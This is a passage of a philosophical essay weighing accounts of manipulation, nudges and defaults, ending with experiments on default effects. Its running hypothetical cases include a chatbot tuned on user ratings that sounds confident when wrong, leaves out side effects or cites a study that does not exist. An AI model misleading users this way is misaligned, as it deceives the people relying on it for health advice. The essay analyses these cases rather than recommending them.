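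Some influences, however, have no sender with the required knowledge. Nguyen describes a food company that tries out recipes and keeps whatever sells. It may end up exploiting people's weakness for sugar and salt although nobody there set out to do so. A chatbot's developers could similarly keep whichever version users rate most highly, and end up with one that sounds confident when it is wrong. They might sincerely believe they had made it more helpful. A defender could extend the condition to developers who ought to have checked, which seems fair for a company giving medical advice to millions of people. But this would require a standard of care, which cue validity doesn't provide.

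The patient's expectations and the sender's knowledge don't settle Parmer's most awkward example, in which a grocer puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the registers. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough. Their shortcut works, since they wanted a satisfactory snack and got one, and they could have kept looking if they had thought it worthwhile. Parmer still considers the grocer manipulative, and plausibly in an objectionable way.

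A defender who says the shortcut failed must be judging it by whether the customers got the best snack in the store. But settling for a good enough option always risks missing a better one, so much sensible satisficing fails by that standard too. Parmer concludes that the grocer relies on the customers to reason well. The layout makes money because they correctly judge that the first snack will do.

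## The reply that manipulation need not bypass reason at all

Some manipulators, like Parmer's grocer, need their targets to reason. Gorin imagines Jones, a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones doubts that God exists, but he quotes the Bible at his rallies because he expects these voters to conclude that he is like them and count that as a reason to vote for him. If they do, he has plausibly manipulated them. Yet he hasn't bypassed their rational capacities, since his plan would fail with people who couldn't draw the inference.

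The voters are also using a shortcut, since they can't observe what Jones believes and treat his biblical references as a cue to it. If Gorin is right, an influence can work through a shortcut, engage reason and still be manipulative. Philosophers who accept this can reject the first of the objection's five steps, that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, and no longer have to say which shortcuts bypass reason.

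One might answer that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning by giving them something false to reason from, so Gorin adds cases in which the target reasons well throughout. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time. To earn her trust, he spends that time giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and truths she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another, a candidate named Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She asks polling experts which other policies are popular, argues persuasively for those, and wins. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons.

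Gorin's explanation starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and pass off bad ones as good. But good reasons can work just as well, so someone who cares only about what works will use them whenever they work best.

These cases are less convincing than the one about Jones. One could say that the man was only preparing to manipulate his friend, and that Green misled voters about her priorities without manipulating them into liking her other policies. Still, a friend who later read the man's diary would probably feel that he had been manipulating her the whole time. Her case also counts against the reply that manipulators trigger shortcuts where the cue fails. Two months of honest advice is a good sign that someone can be trusted, and since he never told the lie, the sign didn't mislead her.

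### True reasons with something left out

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a kind of manipulation that involves neither lies nor bad arguments. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna sincerely believes her strongly pro-choice position is true and justified, and she gives Bob accurate reasons for it. She also knows facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position, but she leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him.

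Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of something.
2. The speaker believes it is true and rationally justified.
3. The speaker knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. The speaker deliberately withholds this information for fear that it would mislead the listener.
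5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the speaker to do this.

Because of the last condition, a lawyer or a salesperson can usually leave things out without rationally manipulating anyone. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesperson is there to sell. A speaker who omits something only for lack of time doesn't meet the fourth condition.

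Breakey points out that people are more persuasive when they seem well informed and frank. Bob is presumably using a shortcut, assuming that Anna would have mentioned any important fact on the other side. This is a sensible assumption to make about frank people, and Anna benefits from it without saying anything false. A chatbot's developers could do the same by having it omit a rare side effect from an otherwise accurate answer because they expect patients to overreact.

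To decide whether Anna manipulated Bob, Breakey only needs to know what Bob could expect of her, not whether his shortcut was rational. But expectations can be unclear or conflict. Anna may think it obvious that she is speaking as an advocate, while Bob has reason to think she is giving him the whole picture. Breakey thinks she may then be manipulating him. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine may have even less idea than Bob of what they aren't being told.

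### Trickery and mistakes

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's "psychological levers", which are beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the true beliefs that are relevant to their situation. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the circumstances and draw attention to what is important. Noggle defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone away from these ideals.

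Noggle means the ideals as the influencer sees them. He compares manipulation with lying, since people lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true. He adds that if the standard were anyone else's, people could often manipulate without knowing it.

On this account, the same technique can be manipulative or harmless, depending on the speaker's aim. Vividly describing starving children is manipulative if the speaker wants to distract the listener from a more important matter, but not if the speaker wants the listener to give the children's suffering its proper weight. Similarly, a pharmacist who uses a steady manner to get customers to believe what the pharmacist thinks is true is not manipulating them. Developers who knowingly let a chatbot invent a study are manipulating patients, even if they think their brand is the best, because they are trying to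 make patients believe in a study that doesn't exist.

However, the account depends on norms for good mental states, and researchers on ecological rationality dispute some of these norms. Noggle's ideal is to attend to everything true and relevant. The rule for heart attack patients works by leaving out most of the hospital's measurements, though all of them are presumably relevant. Suppose a senior doctor trains a junior one to use the rule and disregard the other measurements. The junior doctor's judgments become more accurate, but by Noggle's ideal the junior doctor now attends to too little.

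Noggle can reply that this is manipulation only if the senior doctor considers it a change for the worse. That lets him avoid the dispute about rationality. But then two senior doctors could give the same lesson for the same purpose, and only the one who privately thinks that ignoring information is sloppy would be manipulating anyone. Klenk gives a similar case in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, but Bart's views about whom to trust rule out all the good evidence for doing so. Kelly therefore appeals to Bart's belief that people associated with donkeys belong in office. Kelly holds a strict theory of justification, on which Bart's new belief is unjustified, so on the trickery account Kelly has manipulated him. Klenk is unsure that this is manipulation. It seems odd, at any rate, that Kelly could have avoided manipulating Bart by holding a laxer theory.

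Noggle also accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating people, although he thinks this may be worse than manipulation. Others prefer an objective standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jason Hanna requires that the mental state or reason actually be faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. By that standard, the racist is manipulating people. But applying it requires someone to decide whether a patient swayed by a 90% survival rate has made an error, and Kahneman's and Gigerenzer's followers disagree about that.

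Anne Barnhill, whom the entry also discusses, thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard applies. Her definition also requires the person to fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against their self-interest. A surgeon whose wording leads patients to accept an operation they need may therefore not count as manipulating them. But people who complain that someone manipulated them for their own good would then often be misusing the word.

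Noggle's 2025 book widens the account to cover pressure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty mental state or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgment. To apply this definition to shortcuts, we have to know when using one is a mistake. We can't tell from the definition whether the grocer's customers made a mistake by taking the first snack that would do.

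### Failing to track reasons

Other philosophers ask whether an influence helps or hinders people in responding to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes several definitions of this type. Hanna, for example, suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that make a person's deliberation worse. But we can't tell which means are nonrational without first knowing whether trusting a confident voice is rational, so the objection from shortcuts applies to Hanna's definition almost unchanged.

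Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that those efforts fall short. People can fall short by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's capacity to respond to reasons rather than bypass it, and so turn people's own agency against them.

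People can do the right thing for the wrong reason, and this helps with cases that were difficult for the exploited-heuristic criterion. If Grundmann's party members expel their murderous leader because he looks shady in photographs, they do what they should, but for a bad reason that the public relations manager gave them. Similarly, if a patient takes the best brand of a drug because of a study that doesn't exist, Renzo can say that the developers manipulated the patient even though the choice was right.

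But Renzo then has to say what the right reasons are. The pharmacist's customer takes a pill because the pharmacist seemed sure. If the only good reason for taking it is the trial data, a pharmacist who cultivates a reassuring manner is deliberately getting customers to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo could agree with Levy that the pharmacist's confidence is evidence that the pill is safe, but would then have to say when a cue is strong enough evidence to act on.

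Renzo also has to choose a notion of reason, and the choice affects the two chatbot patients. If a person's reasons depend on what they justifiably believe, both patients responded to their reasons perfectly, and nobody manipulated either of them. If reasons depend on the facts, the sales-tuned chatbot led its user astray and the honest one didn't. The second reading gives the better answer here, and because Renzo requires intention, a doctor who innocently repeats a textbook's error still doesn't count as a manipulator. But it doesn't settle the surgeon's case, because the facts about the operation are the same under either wording.

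Gorin later defined manipulation (2018) as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The failure need not be in the target's thinking. Green's voters responded to good arguments, but her way of choosing those arguments failed to track reasons, because she picked them by polling and would presumably have argued for other policies if those had been more popular.

### Careless influence

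Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* defines manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method. People manipulate when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals to that person any reasons there are to do so. *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds a test of whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Someone who would have used it anyway is careless, and therefore manipulative.

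Jones and Green both fail this test. So does a teenager who nags for a phone, because the teenager would nag whether or not it showed the parent any reason to buy one. Klenk's main target is the view that manipulation is hidden influence, and nagging is a problem for that view. Klenk doesn't require influencers to give arguments. A picture or a show of emotion can reveal reasons if it makes a person more likely to recognize and act on them.

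Two companies might give their chatbots the same confident tone. One makes the tone depend on how strong the evidence is, and would change it if it stopped being a good guide. The other uses the tone because it sells. By Klenk's test, the second company is manipulating its users even when its answers are correct, and we don't have to decide which cases to use when measuring the tone's validity. Like the last version of the exploited-heuristic reply, Klenk's test is based on a lack of care, but it doesn't require the cue to fail.

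As a result, the definition covers a great deal. A pharmacist who gives excellent advice, but wears a white coat only because customers then buy more, is careless about the coat. So is a job candidate who wears a suit because suits get people hired. Klenk accepts that many commercial dealings count as manipulation, as do parents coaxing small children and managers arranging a cafeteria to promote healthy food. He replies that manipulation isn't bad by definition, and that whether it is wrong depends on whether the norms of the situation call for giving reasons. This is consistent, but AI companies that promise not to manipulate people mean something objectionable by the word, so they would still need a way to pick out the objectionable cases.

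Klenk's definition may also be too narrow. Anna chooses what to tell Bob so that he will see what she takes to be the real reasons. She cares about revealing them, perhaps too much, so her behavior does not seem to count as manipulation under Klenk's definition, though Breakey accuses her of it.

Shortcuts also raise the question of what counts as revealing a reason. If the customer's reasons have to be facts about the drug, then any busy expert who says "take two a day" and doesn't care whether the patient understands why is a manipulator. If the expert's training also counts as a reason, a white coat can reveal it, because the customer can think "she's the pharmacist, so she should know". But Klenk wants people to recognize the reasons they act on, and few readers recognize fluency as a reason to believe something. A company that made only its accurate answers fluent would be leading people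 to the truth through a cue they don't notice. It is unclear whether Klenk should count this as revealing reasons to them.

### Two conditions on the influencer

The political theorist Keith Dowding sets conditions for proper persuasion in a democracy instead of defining manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he forbids persuaders to appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. One can turn this approach into a definition of manipulation. Under this definition, an influence is manipulative to some degree unless the influencer offers only what they themselves consider suitable reasons for the conclusion, and intends to be truthful, giving the relevant information and hiding nothing important about their aims.

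This is the most direct answer to the objection from shortcuts. Suppose someone has heard of only one headache remedy and recommends it to a neighbor for that reason. Whether this is good reasoning depends on who has been paying for publicity. Either way, the person hasn't manipulated the neighbor, because they have offered a reason they would act on themselves. We can conclude this without knowing anything about cue validity. A promoter who bought the publicity and gives the same advice, but wouldn't choose a remedy that way, fails the first condition.

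One could similarly ask a chatbot's developers whether they would take a medicine themselves because an answer sounded like this. If they wouldn't, they shouldn't use the tone to persuade others. The conditions are harder to apply to cues that nobody offers as reasons, such as a pharmacist's natural calm or a cafeteria manager's decision to move the fruit to eye level. On a strict reading, influence without a stated or obvious reason can't satisfy the honesty condition, so undisclosed arrangements of this kind are at least mildly manipulative.

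The conditions are also very lenient toward people who believe their own false claims. Under them, someone who sincerely promotes a useless cure doesn't manipulate the people who buy it. That seems right for someone who repeats a rumor to a friend, but less so for a company that never checked its claims. Anna's case is unclear. She gives reasons she accepts and withholds facts she considers misleading, so whether she is being honest depends on whether "relevant" means relevant by her standards or by Bob's.

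### Influence that nobody intended

Most of these definitions refer to what the influencer intends, but people can apparently manipulate without a clear intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. She makes them feel guilty and seems to be manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Marcia Baron suggests it is enough that the manipulator wants someone to do something and is reckless about how to get them to do it.

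Software makes the problem more pressing. The entry describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some behavior, such as buying a product or staying on a platform. It could well settle on messages that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though its designers neither intended nor foresaw this. One could conclude that manipulation needs no intention, or that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers instead say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like".

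Noggle's 1996 account doesn't easily apply here, because the algorithm has no view of what its users ought to believe. Renzo's definition and the two conditions face the same difficulty, since an algorithm may not intend to make people fall short of their reasons and may have no reasons of its own to be honest about. Looking to the designers instead may not help, because they may have been sincere.

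Klenk's definition does better, because disregard for revealing reasons is often easier to find than a plan. Klenk discusses the meditation app Headspace, which reminds users to be mindful. Its designers were careless if they would have sent the same reminders even had these shown nobody a reason to meditate, because the reminders kept people using the app. The same test applies to a chatbot whose developers keep whichever version users rate most highly. If they would have kept a version for its confident wrong answers as readily as for confident right ones, nothing in the process depended on revealing reasons. A company could pass the test while still wanting to make money, provided that it rejected versions that persuaded people by misleading them.

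Klenk's definition still requires someone or something that aims to influence people. To apply it to the algorithm, we have to treat the behavior it selects for as its aim or rely on the designers' aim. Klenk also suspected that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people, because most of them couldn't understand even cause and effect. That was doubtful as a principle and is now out of date, since language models can explain at length why someone should or shouldn't take a drug. But training may have favored such explanations only because users liked them.

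### Where the objection comes back

These philosophers avoid the objection as originally stated because they no longer claim that manipulators bypass reason. They can call the sales-tuned chatbot's developers manipulative and also say that the patient reasoned well, which a simple bypassing test couldn't do. But they still need some idea of good reasons or good mental states, and the objection returns whenever they have to apply that idea to a shortcut. It causes the least trouble when manipulation is judged by the influencer's own standards, as in Noggle's early account and the two conditions. But then careless or foolish people don't count as manipulative if they are sincere.

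The objection is also weaker against a charge of carelessness. The bypassing test was complete only if it could determine whether any given shortcut engaged reason. To accuse developers of carelessness, it may be enough to show that they would have used a cue even if it told patients nothing about whether the drug was safe. Gigerenzer and Kahneman could agree about that even if they disagreed about Linda or the surgeon. Cues such as framing and fluency remain hard cases, because an influencer may care about people's reasons and still not know whether the cue gives them any.

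Another limitation is that Noggle and Klenk both define what it is to act manipulatively, and Klenk says explicitly that his definition doesn't cover what it is to be manipulated. The bypassing test was at least an attempt to describe what happens to the person. If two companies send a patient the same message, one with care and the other without, only the careless company has acted manipulatively, but the patient's thinking may be the same in both cases. A regulator who wants to know how a chatbot affects its users' ability to decide for themselves would still have to study the users.

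## Whether nudges give reasons or go around them

Philosophers have argued at length about how nudges influence people. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* gives two standard examples. Officials can increase organ donation by registering everyone as a donor unless they opt out, and cafeterias can encourage people to eat better by putting fruit at eye level. Neither measure forbids anything or makes it more expensive, and neither gives people information about organs or fruit. They work because people tend to keep the default, the option that applies if they do nothing, and to take what stands out. If those shortcuts are sensible, it is unclear whether using them to steer people bypasses their reason.

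The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and they had a low opinion of these shortcuts. Parmer notes that they describe people as making "pretty bad decisions" and as more like Homer Simpson than Mr. Spock. So their best-known defence of nudging grants that nudges go around reason.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

Thaler and Sunstein conclude that since people's shortcuts will affect their choices whatever anyone does, we may as well arrange the options for people's benefit. Something has to be at eye level in a cafeteria, and if the manager doesn't put fruit there, a retailer may put its most profitable snacks there. A surgeon likewise has to describe an operation by its survival rate, its death rate, or both in some order.

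The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones isn't excused for doing this just because some bumping was inevitable.

The story shows that we can't justify causing an effect on purpose just by pointing out that similar effects happen anyway. But Jones could innocently have stood still and let the crowd push people around. The surgeon's alternatives are less attractive, since even choosing the wording by coin flip would sway the patient, only arbitrarily. Jones also meant to harm his rival, whereas we would probably forgive him for bumping a stranger out of the way of a falling suitcase. So a defender of nudges can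 still appeal to the nudger's good purpose, which may justify a nudge but doesn't show that it engages anyone's reason.

Levy used to accept the argument from unavoidability. He writes in The Philosophers' Magazine that he thought we had to get used to seeing ourselves as partly rational agents and partly irrational objects that somebody will manipulate anyway. He now thinks defenders of nudges conceded too much when they agreed that nudges bypass reason.

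### Two charges against nudges

Douglas distinguishes two complaints that critics often conflate. One is that nudges harness irrationality, meaning they work through an irrational process. The other is that nudges subvert rationality, meaning they make a person's decision-making less rational than it would otherwise be.

A nudge could harness people's irrationality without subverting their rationality, or the reverse. Suppose some voters pick whoever is first on the ballot, and an official moves the best candidate to the top. If picking the first name is irrational, the official has harnessed irrationality, but the voters are no less rational than before. A poster, on the other hand, might persuade diners with sound advice about salt but be so garish that they can't concentrate on what their meal costs. It would subvert their rationality without persuading them through an irrational process.

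Schmidt answers both charges by defining rationality ecologically, as how reliably a way of deciding serves a person's ends in a type of environment. Many of the shortcuts that nudges trigger are rational by that definition, so using them doesn't harness irrationality. And because rationality depends on how well a person's way of deciding fits their surroundings, a nudge can make people more rational by changing the surroundings. For example, an employer who makes a sensible pension plan the default makes employees who stick with defaults more rational, even though they decide the same way as before. Schmidt concludes that a concern for rationality favors more nudging by governments.

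The second answer seems easier to defend, because it requires deciding only whether keeping the default now works better, not whether it was rational to begin with. But the improvement depends on whoever sets the default. If the next pension manager picks an expensive fund, the employees' habit will serve them badly. Schmidt's definition requires a way of deciding to work reliably, and this one could stop working well after a change of manager, which is a realistic possibility.

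Gigerenzer, whose research Schmidt's defence resembles, is more wary. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, he objects to justifying nudges by people's supposed irrationality, though he has nothing against nudges as such, such as the fly etched into airport urinals to reduce spillage. He thinks this justification blames individual minds for problems that institutions cause by taking advantage of people, and wrongly suggests that educating people is hopeless.

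The philosopher Grant Rozeboom accepts that nudges often make people more rational and better at governing themselves, but he denies that a nudger therefore treats people as rational. One can treat someone as rational by valuing their capacity to reason, and so protecting and improving it, or by recognizing their authority to make their own decisions. Someone who secretly hides a colleague's phone to help them concentrate has probably improved the colleague's thinking, but has also made a decision that was the colleague's to make. Rozeboom thinks the complaint about nudges concerns authority, so Schmidt's evidence that nudges improve people's decisions doesn't answer it.

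This seems right about respect, but it doesn't help a defender of the bypassing test much, because the colleague reasons better with the phone hidden. If hiding it was wrong because the colleague had the right to decide, we can explain the wrong without claiming that anything bypassed the colleague's reason.

### Implicit recommendations

Levy makes a stronger claim than Schmidt. He thinks the processes nudges trigger are reasoning processes, and a nudge typically gives them a reason. *Nudges and Reasoning*, in Practical Ethics, points out that an option is usually the default because most people find it good enough or because experts chose it. An employee who keeps the default pension contribution is therefore taking advice, even if nobody said anything. Levy extends this to frames and to positions in a list, since the first option in many lists is more likely to be the best.

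There is some evidence for this. Douglas describes an experiment in which Craig McKenzie and colleagues gave people a choice between two options and presented one as the default to some participants. Those participants were more likely to explain their choice by saying it was "what the experimenters wanted". They evidently took the default as a message, although doing what an experimenter wants is not quite the same as taking good advice.

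Levy also notes that a candidate's position on the ballot mainly sways voters who know little about the candidates or hardly care who wins, as we should expect if voters treat the position as a weak recommendation. People also rely more on defaults when they are tired or distracted, which critics attribute to laziness. Levy replies that someone who is temporarily bad at judging has more reason than usual to take advice.

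Levy doesn't think that speed or lack of awareness counts against a mental process. A hiker who jumps back from a snake-shaped stick has responded sensibly to the evidence, and expert handball players choose worse moves when they have time to think. Careful thought can also go wrong. In his example, people tend to accept the argument that Dumbo must be an elephant because all elephants have big ears and so does Dumbo. The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would imply that a big-eared rabbit is an elephant.

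On this view, a harmful nudge is like a lie because both give a reasoning process bad input. Levy therefore recommends worrying less about being nudged and more about who is nudging us and whether we should trust them.

### Grundmann's reply

According to Grundmann, Levy has to show both that a nudge could work by giving a reason and that it actually does. Grundmann limits the dispute to what he calls brute nudges, which act only on fast, automatic processes. A calorie label is not a brute nudge, because people read it and think about it.

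His main objection is that heuristics respond to cues, which are not reasons even when they are reliable. He thinks a reason has to support a belief in a way that lets one infer the belief from it. Suppose someone can recall more plane crashes than drownings and concludes that plane crashes are more common. The person has relied on how easily examples come to mind, and nothing follows from that about how often planes crash.

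This standard looks too strict. The conclusion becomes reasonable if we add the premise that people generally find common events easier to recall. A patient's belief in what a doctor says needs a similar premise, since the fact that the doctor said something doesn't by itself imply that it is true. Grundmann remarks that it isn't clear whether knowledge from testimony rests on evidence or only on reliable cues. If it rests only on cues, his distinction would group trusting a doctor with keeping a default, and the bypassing test would again count ordinary trust as a failure to reason.

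Grundmann also accuses Levy of making some nudges sound more intellectual than they are. Even if a default conveys a recommendation, he says, many people keep it simply because changing it takes effort. In the same paper he denied that peers' behavior is a reason to copy them. After Levy objected that agreement among peers is often excellent evidence, Grundmann accepted that it can be, but doubted that people respond to it as evidence.

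The doubt rests on cases where an influence seems to persist even though people have information that should cancel it:

- **Shelves.** Shoppers learn that a supermarket has distributed its products over the shelves at random. Grundmann is sure they would still slightly prefer products at eye level.
- **Lines.** In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a reference line. When people secretly working for Asch gave an obviously wrong answer, participants agreed with them 37% of the time.
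- **Eyes.** People put money for coffee into a box more often when a large picture of watching eyes hangs behind the machine. They know that a picture can't see them.

Levy's explanation has the advantage of covering many kinds of nudge, whereas laziness might explain why people keep defaults but not why the word "loss" puts them off. Grundmann answers that an explanation can be too unified, as conspiracy theories are, and that different nudges may work in different ways. He adds that a loss frame also affects people considering a hypothetical case, where nobody is advising them. But somebody worded the case, and readers may take the wording as a hint.

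### Cancelling the information

Gadsby, replying to Levy's *Bad Beliefs*, suggested telling people that a cue carries no information and seeing whether its effect shrinks. Levy and Grundmann could both accept this test.

Suppose that 40% of employees choose a certain plan when no plan is the default, and 60% choose it when it is the default, an effect of 20 percentage points. If only 45% choose it after learning that a coin flip selected the default, the effect falls to 5 points. This suggests that about three quarters of the original effect depended on employees taking the default as a recommendation. A default could therefore work partly by giving people a reason and partly by going around their reasons.

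Grundmann's three cases come out differently under this test. He predicts that shoppers would still prefer products at eye level if they were told that the arrangement was random, but he cites no experiment that checked this. He attributes the remaining preference to those products being easier to pick up. But as Douglas observes, being easier to reach is arguably a small reason to choose something. A shopper who chooses a product to save a little effort isn't ignoring reasons, even though they aren't taking a recommendation. To rule out this effect, an experimenter would have to make all the options equally easy to choose.

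Parmer distinguishes reasons that outweigh a consideration from reasons that show it was never a reason at all. Asch's participants could see evidence that the others were wrong, but that evidence could only outweigh the others' testimony. Nobody had told them that the others were acting, which would have shown that the testimony was no reason at all. Someone may also agree with a group aloud without believing what it says.

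The picture of the eyes is better evidence for Grundmann, because everyone knows it gives no information about who is watching. It might still remind people that they owe money for the coffee, a reason to pay that they already had. Grundmann considers a related suggestion, that the picture shows the request for money is serious, and replies that the picture works better than even a serious request.

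Douglas also cites a study in which Floor Kroese and colleagues arranged food so that people would notice the healthy options. Only 3 of 91 participants later identified the nudge, and it worked equally well whether or not the researchers told people that it was meant to encourage healthy eating. Douglas reasons that if people were responding to a recommendation, they should have responded more strongly once they knew for certain that someone was making it. But the disclosure confirmed the recommendation, and Levy can say that people had already understood it without being able to report it. To test Levy's view properly, the researchers would have had to tell some customers that the arrangement was random.

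Even if an effect disappears when people learn that the cue is empty, they may have given the cue too much weight before. Grundmann argues that the default for organ donation changes the number of donors more than years of open appeals by politicians and doctors. It would be strange for an unspoken recommendation to be so much more persuasive than a spoken one. However, an opt-out system also makes donors of people who have never thought about donation, so some of the difference may come from people whom the default didn't persuade of anything.

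Grundmann calls his conclusion tentative and agrees with Levy that the question needs more experiments. He also cites an analysis of many studies which suggests that defaults work mainly because people take them as implicit recommendations and because people prefer the status quo. If so, Grundmann and Levy are each partly right even about this one kind of nudge.

A defender of the bypassing test could use the experiment to define bypassing, and say that an influence bypasses reason to the extent that it persists after people learn that its cue carries no information. Researchers could then measure bypassing. But the sales-tuned chatbot would not count as bypassing the patient's reason, because the patient would presumably stop believing its answer on learning that the cited study didn't exist.

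### The thirst drug

Douglas thinks that Schmidt's and Levy's defences prove too much, because they also seem to cover influences that nearly everyone would reject. His main example is the hormone spray in the cold prison cafeteria, which makes prisoners thirsty so that they will drink more water. The prisoners know about the spray, but they have nowhere else to eat. Applied to this case, Schmidt's reasoning goes as follows:

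1. The body makes the same hormone when it is short of water, and drinking when thirsty usually serves people's ends. The process is therefore rational by Schmidt's definition, and the spray doesn't harness irrationality.
2. In the cold room, the prisoners' thirst doesn't make them drink enough. With the spray, responding to thirst serves their ends more reliably, so the spray makes them more rational.
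3. Neither charge against nudges therefore applies to the spray.

Yet it seems wrong to say that the staff are treating the prisoners as rational agents. Schmidt might reply that the spray works on the prisoners' chemistry and not on their minds. But ordinary advice also starts with a physical process, since speech makes the listener's eardrums vibrate. Perhaps only the last step before the decision matters. Douglas then asks us to imagine that the prisoners notice their thirst and reflect on whether to have some water. The last step is now reasoning, but the spray seems no more respectful than before.

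A more promising reply is that the spray doesn't give the prisoners a reason, whereas a server who tells them that spinach is full of vitamins does. A picture of a healthy heart beside the salad arguably does too. But putting the salad at eye level doesn't obviously give them a reason, so Schmidt has to rely on Levy to defend that placement.

Douglas doubts that Levy can provide it. He imagines someone who finds a receipt on the ground and always assumes that a stranger left it there to recommend the shop. Even if a stranger once did leave a receipt for that reason, this person hasn't recognized the recommendation, because they would have assumed there was one anyway. Prisoners who choose whatever is at eye level may also be failing to recognize a recommendation, if they would choose it just as readily when the staff had stocked the shelves to save time.

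Levy could instead say that a nudge indicates only that people have a reason to choose something, and that people recognize this if they respond more when they have the reason. For example, the eye-level salad might work best on prisoners with high blood sugar. But the hormone spray might also work best on the most dehydrated prisoners, so by this standard it would give them a reason to drink.

Defenders of nudges can either find a relevant difference between nudges and the spray or accept that drugging people without their consent can treat them as rational. The test of cancelling the information may supply a difference. Prisoners who learn that the staff release the spray at random will still feel thirsty, whereas a recommendation loses its appeal when people learn that nobody made it. But this distinguishes the spray only from nudges that pass the test, and a frame may still feel persuasive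 after people learn that it carries no information. Being able to ignore that feeling doesn't distinguish the frame from the spray either, because prisoners can also feel thirsty and decide not to drink.

We may also be reacting to the spray because, as Douglas mentions, it may infringe the prisoners' right to bodily integrity. If that is what bothers us, the case is weaker evidence against Schmidt and Levy, because an influence can engage someone's reason and still violate their rights.

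### Reasoning well for someone else's benefit

Parmer also thinks that people can reason well when nudged, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He sets three requirements for responsible nudging. The nudge should trigger a heuristic that is a good rule for the situation. Using the heuristic should involve the person's own view of what they have reason to do. And the person should be able to stop and choose differently if they see a reason to.

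The grocer who puts high-profit snacks by the entrance can meet all three. Parmer considers whether the customers might still fail to guide their own actions, perhaps because the wish for the snack isn't truly their own. He finds no sign of this and points out that the grocer's plan works better if the wish is their own, because then they have no interest in resisting it. He concludes that the grocer leaves the customers' control over their actions intact and uses it to undermine some other part of their autonomy. He doesn't settle which part, so his explanation is less convincing than the example.

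The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that philosophers still don't agree on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. If Parmer is right about the grocer, listing the mechanisms won't be enough, because the same good rule can serve either the customer or the store. Levy would probably agree, since he accepts that people can manipulate each other with true statements. An employer might make an expensive pension fund the default because the fund pays the employer a commission. The employees take the default as advice, and would ignore it if they learned that a coin flip had selected it, but they don't know about the commission.

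## Experiments on defaults, framing, disclosure and boosts

Employees who take a default pension plan as advice are inferring something about whoever chose it. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on whether people make such inferences about organ donation and retirement saving. Participants who were more willing to donate their own organs were also more likely to think that others should, and that donation should be the default, so the choice of default was a cue to the chooser's attitudes. In other experiments, participants who learned which default some policymakers had chosen inferred what the policymakers wanted for themselves and for others.

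*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* repeated three of these experiments with 602 Americans and got the same results. It also added a condition in which the policymakers set no default. Participants thought that leaving people unenrolled was closer to setting no default than enrolling them was. An employer therefore probably conveys more by enrolling everyone in a plan than by enrolling nobody.

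McKenzie and colleagues claim only that these inferences explain part of a default's effect, and it is harder to say how much. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.68, meaning a default shifted choices by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Effects were larger where the default seemed to express an endorsement, or where people saw it as something they already had. Grundmann relied on this analysis when he allowed that Levy might be partly right. But the analysis compares studies that also differ in other ways, so it can't establish what caused the larger effects.

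Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012), in *The default pull*, tried to create a default that students wouldn't read as a recommendation. In each of four rounds, 82 students divided ten points, worth 25 cents each, between themselves and a stranger. The screen listed the possible divisions in random order and sometimes had the top one already selected, as if by accident. Students whose first screen had "give everything" selected gave away an average of $3.14 of their $10, while those whose first screen had "keep everything" selected gave $1.47. Few students gave everything away even when that was the default. Many searched the list for an even split instead, so they weren't just saving effort.

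The researchers conclude that the default changed what students wanted without advising them. They point out that only 3 of the 37 students they asked said it had affected their choices. But the default clearly did affect them, so people are evidently poor judges of this. The researchers also asked 26 other students, who had noticed the selected option, why it was there. Eighteen suspected an attempt to influence them, so some may have taken the default as a hint.

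### What a choice of words gives away

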